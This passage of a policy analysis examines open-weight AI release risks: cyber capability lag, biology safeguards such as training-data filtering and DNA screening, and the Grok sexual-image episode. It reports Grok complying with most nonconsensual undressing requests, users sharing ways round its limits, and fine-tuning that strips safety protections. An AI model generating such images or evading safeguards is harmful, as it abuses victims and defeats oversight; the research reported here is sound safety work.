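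Most estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found it about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with open models further behind in hacking than in general ability.

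The estimates differ partly because the tests involve different kinds of tasks. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. But real attacks take many steps, so the longer gap may be more relevant to serious harm.

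Another reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. GLM-5.2 scored 14 points below Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview on a public set of programming problems, and 38 points below it on a set that CAISI created and kept private. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of task, since the private test involves rewriting whole programs in another language. Still, estimates that rely on public tests probably understate the lag.

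All these figures describe past progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody yet knew how long open developers would need to reach that score. AISI similarly warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

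Most of the 2026 estimates of the lag fall between about three and seven months. If the next lag is similar, an American ban on publishing a model as good as the best closed ones would delay public access to its abilities by about half a year or less. The delay would be shorter for a weaker model, such as gpt-oss. Postponing publication for the same length of time would protect nearly as well as a permanent ban, which would add little once an equal foreign model was available. In the meantime, the developer could give vetted defenders access to the model. The case for a permanent ban would be stronger if foreign developers stopped publishing their best models, or if American releases were helping them catch up.

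Defenders also lose a tool when an open model is unavailable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in 2026. Cost also matters to both attackers and defenders. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At V4-Pro's price, an attacker can afford many more failed attempts and a defender can check many more systems.

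### Tests of later open models

There is little sign that developers repeated OpenAI's exercise for the open-weight models of 2026. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. The government institutes tested it only after anyone could download it, and AISI planned to do the same with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

CAISI and AISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models, as OpenAI had done in its tests, but they did not simulate an attacker. CAISI did not test a version without the model's trained refusals, and AISI made no special effort to get the model's best performance. The refusals may not have mattered much for hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an attack on flawed software. But neither institute measured how much training the model for hacking could improve it.

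Z.ai has since helped to write stricter advice, in a framework published with Concordia AI in November 2026, which says that open-weight models should trigger safety measures at lower levels of capability than hosted ones. Tse and colleagues propose judging each model by where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society can cope. The staged release of GLM-5.3 gave security partners time to examine it before publication, though early access is not the same as training a copy for misuse.

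*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends describing the imagined attacker in detail before testing begins, including their skills, money, equipment and time. This would make results easier to compare and stop a developer from choosing a weak attacker after seeing the scores, but it would not settle how much risk to accept.

Clearing a model for release also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. By June, open-weight models had roughly matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, though that is weak evidence of how much they would help with weapons. If an open-weight developer reaches the same point in biology, it will no longer be able to confidently answer no to OpenAI's first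 question.

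## Biological misuse: leaving knowledge out of the model and screening DNA orders

A developer that can't rule out its model helping someone make a biological weapon can keep the weights private. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies couldn't rule this out for new models in 2025 and released them with extra safeguards. Filters on a provider's servers can't protect a published model, but two narrower measures could still help. The developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, or governments can require DNA suppliers to refuse dangerous orders, whichever model the buyer used.

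### Removing hazardous text before training

A language model learns facts from its training data, so a developer can try to keep a fact out of the model by removing the documents that contain it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team came from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The researchers filtered the data in two stages. A simple program first searched for terms common in papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A second program, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest by their content. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged, 8 to 9% of the documents. The two-stage filter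 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. They had trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half of these correctly, compared with a quarter for random guessing. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

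The researchers mainly tested whether someone could teach the models the knowledge that had been left out. They fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the filtered topics, over 10,000 training steps, and the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such protection quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which did not weaken the filtered models' resistance. Businesses routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own work, so they could remove a weaker protection by accident.

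Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so many documents may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models still answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second protection after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of protections held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. They point out that the model may add little, since a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That is less reassuring if the passage is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

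Also, 300 million tokens is not a large amount. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, and a few thousand more steps would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting good material would be harder for an attacker than paying for computing. The public questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous text would be harder to get. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how much such effort would achieve.

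The largest gpt-oss model has 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A bigger model might infer some missing facts from the general biology left in its training data, and these experiments can't show whether it would. Filtering may also suit biology better than other risks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive language. Hacking skill would probably be harder to filter out because it draws heavily on ordinary programming.

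### Later tests of filtering

Two later teams tested filtering on medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for hazardous biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of each article. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest had as little medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for models larger than those tested.

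Their results on fine-tuning are less favourable to the kind of filtering used in *Deep Ignorance*. They compared filtering with "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much medical text after filtering out words and phrases as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after filtering out whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues had also filtered out whole documents, and reported a more than tenfold advantage over protections added after training. The two teams used different topics, models and protections, so both results may be right, but developers evidently cannot count on a tenfold advantage.

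Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the documents that filtering had removed to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Protection | Smallest model (113 million parameters) | Largest model (about 1 billion) |
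|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

*Tokens of medical text needed to undo each protection, from Glarou and Jaggi. Some settings differ between the two sizes.*

Suppression raised the amount of text needed to restore the largest model from about 100,000 tokens with filtering alone to about 2 million. Even 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training data. The figure for filtering alone is strikingly low, about the length of a novel, compared with 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of this difference probably comes from how each team measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once a model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered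 one, and a model may pick up the style of such articles before it learns their facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions.

The most direct challenge is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Rosati, Carbo and colleagues re-examined the original *Deep Ignorance* models and argue, from a limited set of runs, that the missing knowledge did not cause the resistance measured there. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a developer's statement that it filtered its data as proof of safety. Somebody would have to try to restore the knowledge in the finished model, much as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss for misuse. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

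### How filtering compares with withholding the weights

An attacker can avoid both filtering and a ban on publication by using somebody else's unfiltered model. In the earlier worked example, a ban prevents 100 × (1 − *s*) units of harm, where *s* is the substitution share. If filtering removes a share *f* of the harm that depends on this particular model, it prevents 100 × *f* × (1 − *s*) units, which is 100 × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *s*) fewer than a ban prevents.

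If, for illustration, *f* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.6, the ban prevents 40 units and filtering prevents 32. If *s* is only 0.1, the ban prevents 90 and filtering prevents 72. Filtering always prevents a fraction *f* of what the ban would, so unlike a chokepoint control, it can never prevent more than the ban, though it can come close.

Nobody knows *f* for a leading model. The experiments measure how much text it takes to restore the missing knowledge, but the harm prevented also depends on whether attackers can gather that text and are willing to try.

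Filtering lets the public keep the model's other abilities. The main drawback is for scientists, since some of the removed knowledge also helps people develop vaccines and treatments. Rathi and Radford found that filtering slightly weakened performance in biology, the field closest to what they had removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of hosted models access to a database of the missing material. A developer could release the filtered model openly and host a version with the database for vetted laboratories.

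### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order synthetic DNA online. A supplier makes the sequence of genetic letters the customer specifies and ships it. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that this technology could be misused. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe how companies and the government have reacted step by step since then. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA.)

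Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes screening from a supplier's point of view. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many suppliers follow a common procedure through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but membership is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that screens can lose business to one that doesn't.

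It is unclear how much of the market screens its orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These goals suggest that the industry still falls short of those levels. Even if 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given dangerous order, 28% of all suppliers would still fill it. A refused buyer can go to another supplier, so it matters a great deal whether the first one reports the order.

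Screening software also has trouble with new designs. Gammack says that databases of known threats work less well for AI-designed sequences that look unlike anything in nature. Outsiders can't easily establish how often today's systems fail, partly because there is good reason not to publish detailed test results. Monrad and colleagues want suppliers and governments to keep back enough information that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let an order through, and detailed results would work against that. Without them, the public and the courts largely have to trust that screening protects as well as withholding a model would.

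### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy these materials from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

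A 2024 framework already required recipients of federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance under that framework, but NIST will now test both them and their software. The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

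Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. This is a serious gap for a measure meant to stop a lone attacker, who is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in the journal *Science*. In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money for it.

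Congress could extend screening to every buyer. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, which would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. It and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending in November. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar rules for that state. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June in favour of compulsory screening. The letter warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode", a passage that the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted to the White House later that month. The AI companies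 have an interest in screening because it puts the work on other firms, but the DNA manufacturers that would do this work also asked for the rule.

Britain also published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. That may work for large exporters, but it would give suppliers with no American customers no reason to screen.

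### How much AI helps beginners

The need for either measure depends on how much a model helps someone who wants to cause harm. Models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement, which people usually learn from someone more experienced.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, in a Massachusetts laboratory. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. No participants received written procedures or training in the techniques.

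The five tasks approximated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants practised measuring liquids, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced the virus and measured RNA. The main result was the share who completed all three of the middle tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the true effect of AI could have been anything from a large reduction to a rise of about 160%.

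The other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI who succeeded also tended to do so earlier, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and beginners would have had trouble noticing the mistakes.

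The trial was too small for what it was meant to measure. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the three tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is good evidence against a huge effect for beginners using those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

A moderate effect could still matter when the harm is very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beginners without AI have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If AI raised that chance by the trial's central estimate, it would add about 40 expected deaths a year. At the top of the plausible range it would add about 160, and at the bottom it would slightly reduce the danger. An attack also takes many successive steps.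 If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent steps, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely, although the trial's main result gives no sign of such an increase.

The trial was also easier than a real attack because it left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from beginning to end. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither controlled the design.

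Another experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, and 47 people with programming experience did the longer ones. This kind of study can show whether AI helps people find and apply knowledge, but not whether they could then do the laboratory work.

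The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. Most were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 was added only in the trial's last weeks. Open-weight models usually lag by three to seven months, so they probably reached a similar general level around the beginning of 2026. The trial is therefore most useful for judging models that anyone can already download. Deciding whether to release the next open-weight model requires a newer trial, which would take months to run while models kept improving.

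### Withholding weights or relying on screening

People who would still restrict weights argue that one dangerous DNA order missed by screening could be enough for a disaster, and that the developer couldn't withdraw the model afterwards. Özcan and colleagues think developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Filtering training data doesn't yet meet that standard, because the published experiments used small models and gave conflicting results on how long the protection lasts. Screening doesn't meet it either, because private buyers can still go to a supplier that checks nothing.

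The case against restriction is that screening DNA orders can stop a buyer who used a Chinese open-weight model, a hosted model with poor safeguards or no AI at all, while a ban on American weights would stop none of these buyers. Gronvall would also fund better vaccines and hospitals, which help against natural epidemics too.

The two measures stop different attackers, though both sides tend to discuss attackers in general. A state weapons programme could make its own DNA and probably doesn't need a published model. Beginners are the easiest to stop at the supplier, and the trial suggests most would fail in the laboratory anyway. The most worrying attacker may be someone in between, with laboratory training but gaps in knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that people with expertise can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help them more than it helped the trial's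 participants. Such people are also more likely to know other ways of obtaining a pathogen. Screening is weakest against this group, and the trial doesn't show how much a model would help them.

If a new model gave such people help that no other model could, withholding it would protect better than today's screening of DNA orders until someone released an equally helpful model. Otherwise, even patchy screening would protect better than withholding the model.

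The American screening timetable is a problem for models that do give such help. If a developer published one in January 2027, the full federal screening policy would still be about nine months away, and even then it would not cover private buyers. Foreign developers could catch up before October, in which case waiting would not keep the knowledge from the public until screening was ready. Congress could do more to close that gap by extending screening to private buyers and bringing the date forward than by prolonging a ban on American weights.

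## AI-made sexual images: blocking Grok, and banning the use instead

People make sexual images of others with AI every day, and many victims find out, so if somebody counts the cases, a measure that reduces this abuse should show results within weeks. Biological attacks, by contrast, are so rare that a government may never learn whether DNA screening works. Making sexual images also doesn't require a leading model, since the small image generators that NTIA pointed to in 2024 are good enough, and many have been public for years.

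Even so, the best-documented wave of such images came from a hosted model, Grok. It is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In January 2026 three countries blocked Grok because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs.

### How many images Grok made

In late 2025, X users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

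To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images. One picked out pictures of women and the other classified those as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. It applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made over a slightly longer period and estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

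Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, close to the newspaper's average of 200,000.

All these methods rely on what a picture looks like, so they can't show whether the person in it had agreed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted ordinary swimwear as revealing. Its estimate for children is even less certain. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and age is often hard to judge from a picture.

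### The restrictions and the blocks

On 8 January X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such pictures on X in countries where they are illegal, DW reported.

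The research group AI Forensics measured Grok's public output before and after the first restriction. About half the images in its sample showed people in minimal clothing in the last week of December, and fewer than 10% did by 13–14 January (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Verified users, who kept access, had made only 22% of the images before the change. If they kept making as many images and nobody else subscribed, the number of revealing images fell by about 95%.

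That estimate is rough, and the craze may have been fading anyway. Most of the fall in the share of revealing images also came too early for X's 14 January announcement to have had much effect on it. X may have changed the system without saying so, or users may have stopped asking for them. The national blocks probably don't explain the fall, because removing all users in two countries should reduce the number of images but not the share that are revealing.

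Nobody seems to have counted the images that people in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines made before and after the blocks, so the blocks' direct effect is unknown. A block keeps local users from both Grok's private app and its public account, unless they use a VPN, but a user in another country can still use Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo. X's restrictions protected people in every country from public humiliation on that site, but Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

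To test what the Grok chatbot would still produce, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave it clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time. A hosted model's safeguards can therefore stop simple requests like these about as well as a block can, while leaving the rest of the chatbot available. They may be less effective against determined users. Indicator noted that people on Telegram were exchanging advice on getting round Grok's limits.

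Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January. Its regulator said X had confirmed that the required security measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Philippines had reopened access by 26 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X committed in writing to improving the service and preventing misuse, and officials reserved the right to suspend Grok again (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)).

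As with Italy's block of ChatGPT, officials could demand changes by threatening to keep the service closed. But it isn't clear how much the blocks contributed, because X had already limited image-making before the first one began, and Britain and California opened investigations in the same week as its second announcement. X's promises were also weaker than Italy's nine published conditions. Reuters ran its second test four days after Malaysia reopened access. Its reporters were outside Malaysia, so the result doesn't prove that X broke its promises to that country, but officials could have run the same fifty or so requests from Kuala Lumpur before lifting the block.

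### Banning the tool or the image

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate sexual images of children. No company may offer these systems in the EU, and organisations may not use any AI system to make this material.

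William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a provider breaks the rule if its system's purpose is to make such images. A provider also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images "without significant technical modification" and the system lacks safeguards that reliably prevent this. Merely being able to produce them doesn't make a system illegal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

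The second condition covers hosted chatbots such as Grok, whose provider can add a filter or train the model to refuse. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose image model with published weights, because users can often switch off a filter by changing a few lines of code. If regulators treat switching off the filter as a significant modification, developers can comply by adding a safeguard that gives almost no protection. If they don't, the narrower measure may become a broad EU ban on publishing any image model that can draw naked people realistically.

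Developers could remove sexual images from the training data, one of the measures suggested in the law's recitals. Users would then have to retrain the model to misuse it, and retraining looks more like a significant modification than deleting a filter does. Developers who publish only weights could also argue that the ban doesn't apply to them, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from the complete system built around it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

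The EU ban also doesn't cover everything Grok produced in January. Much of its output was pictures of women in bikinis, which can humiliate them but may not show their intimate parts. And the AI Act's duties generally don't bind individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who runs a downloaded model at home is usually subject only to their country's criminal law.

British law covers more of what people do in private. Creating a sexual fake of an adult without consent is a crime in Britain even if the creator never shares it, and X cited this law when it blocked the feature there, TechSpot reported. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would also make it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. In December 2025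 the government said it would also ban tools designed to undress adults.

Under the wording about children, people could still lawfully own an ordinary open-weight image model, because nobody made or adapted it for abuse. Owning a copy fine-tuned on abusive images would be a crime, even on a computer that is never online. This rule is much narrower than a ban on weights, and it covers files people already have.

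The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't regulate AI models. Someone who makes an image with an open-weight model and keeps it private doesn't break this law, and neither does the model's developer. The removal duty helps a victim who finds the image, but copies may have spread by then.

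Britain's online-safety regulator also wants platforms to act before a victim complains. In September Ofcom (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. One common method compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images already reported. X used this method before the Grok episode, according to AI Forensics. It can stop people from reposting a known image, but it can't detect a newly generated one because there is no fingerprint to match.

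Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January, and it was still open in October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). The case concerns X as a platform. AI Forensics noted that the EU's equivalent rules for large platforms likewise didn't cover Grok's separate website and apps. The EU's new ban on tools does cover them for nudity and explicit acts, since it applies wherever a provider offers the system.

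### Closing sites, app stores and payments

Many people who want such images go to websites built to make them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, identified 181 nudification sites that together averaged more than 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). The day after the EU ban began, nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable in the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026)). One day is too short to judge the ban, but regulators can compare later traffic with these visitor figures.

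Site operators can hide abroad, so the Commission is also putting pressure on the companies that lead people to them. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. Removing an app from a store does the public very little harm, and casual users may not look further, but it doesn't close the websites or affect people who run their own models.

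The best evidence on what happens when a large site closes comes from MrDeepfakes, a forum for fake pornography. It shut down on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its services, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined activity on three other forums over 48 weeks. They used each forum's sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate how the section for fakes would have developed without the closure and the vote. Activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums, and posts and requests for fakes increased.

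The authors conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking. That is plausible, but the study doesn't measure total activity, because it leaves out the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. On one forum, the increase began before either event. The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the removal duty. The study is good evidence that passing a law and losing one site didn't deter people on these forums, but it can't show whether enforced removal works.

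Payment firms can pressure sites that depend on revenue. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that money seems to be one of the main motives for making these images, but they also cite research in which sites replaced lost payment services with cryptocurrency or other sources of income. People who make fakes for revenge or amusement don't need a payment service.

### The part open-weight models play

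In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make such images. They could then produce as many as they liked offline, where nobody could detect it. The charity also found that people had used Grok's app, which runs on a hosted model, to make sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

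Users who fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person can save the changes in a small add-on file, which others can download and use with the same model. In 2025 Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, researchers at Oxford, found that public sites hosted almost 35,000 such files for making deepfakes of identifiable people. The files had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, and 96% depicted women. Making a file took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Many were plainly intended for making sexual images, though not every file led to one.

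A model-sharing site can delete an add-on that depicts a real woman and keep the general model, which illustrators and film-makers also use. Civitai, one of the largest such sites, banned content depicting real people in May 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study that maps the technology behind these images, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography. The ban made the add-ons harder to find, but it couldn't remove the copies people already had, and anyone with photos of a person can make a new add-on.

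It is unclear what share of abusive images comes from downloaded models. Researchers can count files on a sharing site, visits to a nudification site or posts by Grok, but they can't count images that people make at home and never share. Nudification sites can also run on open-weight models, so the same image may count as coming from both a hosted service and an open-weight model.

### What a ban on new weights would prevent

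Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. But people went on using and modifying version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier and could produce nudity. A government that banned new image models today would have the same problem on a larger scale.

The substitution share for such a ban is therefore probably close to 1, so even weak controls on app stores, payments and sharing sites could prevent more harm than the ban. For example, if 95% of the harm would continue with models people already have, the ban would prevent 5%. Controls that stopped 10% of the harm, whichever model was used, would prevent twice as much.

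Supporters of a ban can reply that later models will produce more convincing images and longer videos, and that victims may suffer more when nobody can tell a recording is fake. A ban might delay some of that, though a foreign developer could still publish the better model. Better quality is also only part of the problem, because a fake nude that looks real enough to classmates can already do great harm.

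X's restrictions on Grok may have prevented a great deal of casual abuse, even though open-weight models could often substitute for Grok. Grok let any user post a sexual image publicly in reply to the victim's own photo, without special software or a visit to another site. Many of the people who did this in January would probably not have set up an image model at home. People who wanted private images could still use Grok's app, a nudification site or their own computer.

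The largest gap in the narrower measures is private use of models people have already downloaded, which involves no app store, payment firm or platform that could refuse service. A ban on creating the images applies in principle, but the police usually learn of an image only when someone shares it or threatens the victim with it, or when they search a device for another reason. Britain's offence of possessing a tool would let prosecutors act on a tool found on a device, but it wouldn't help the police identify whose device to search.

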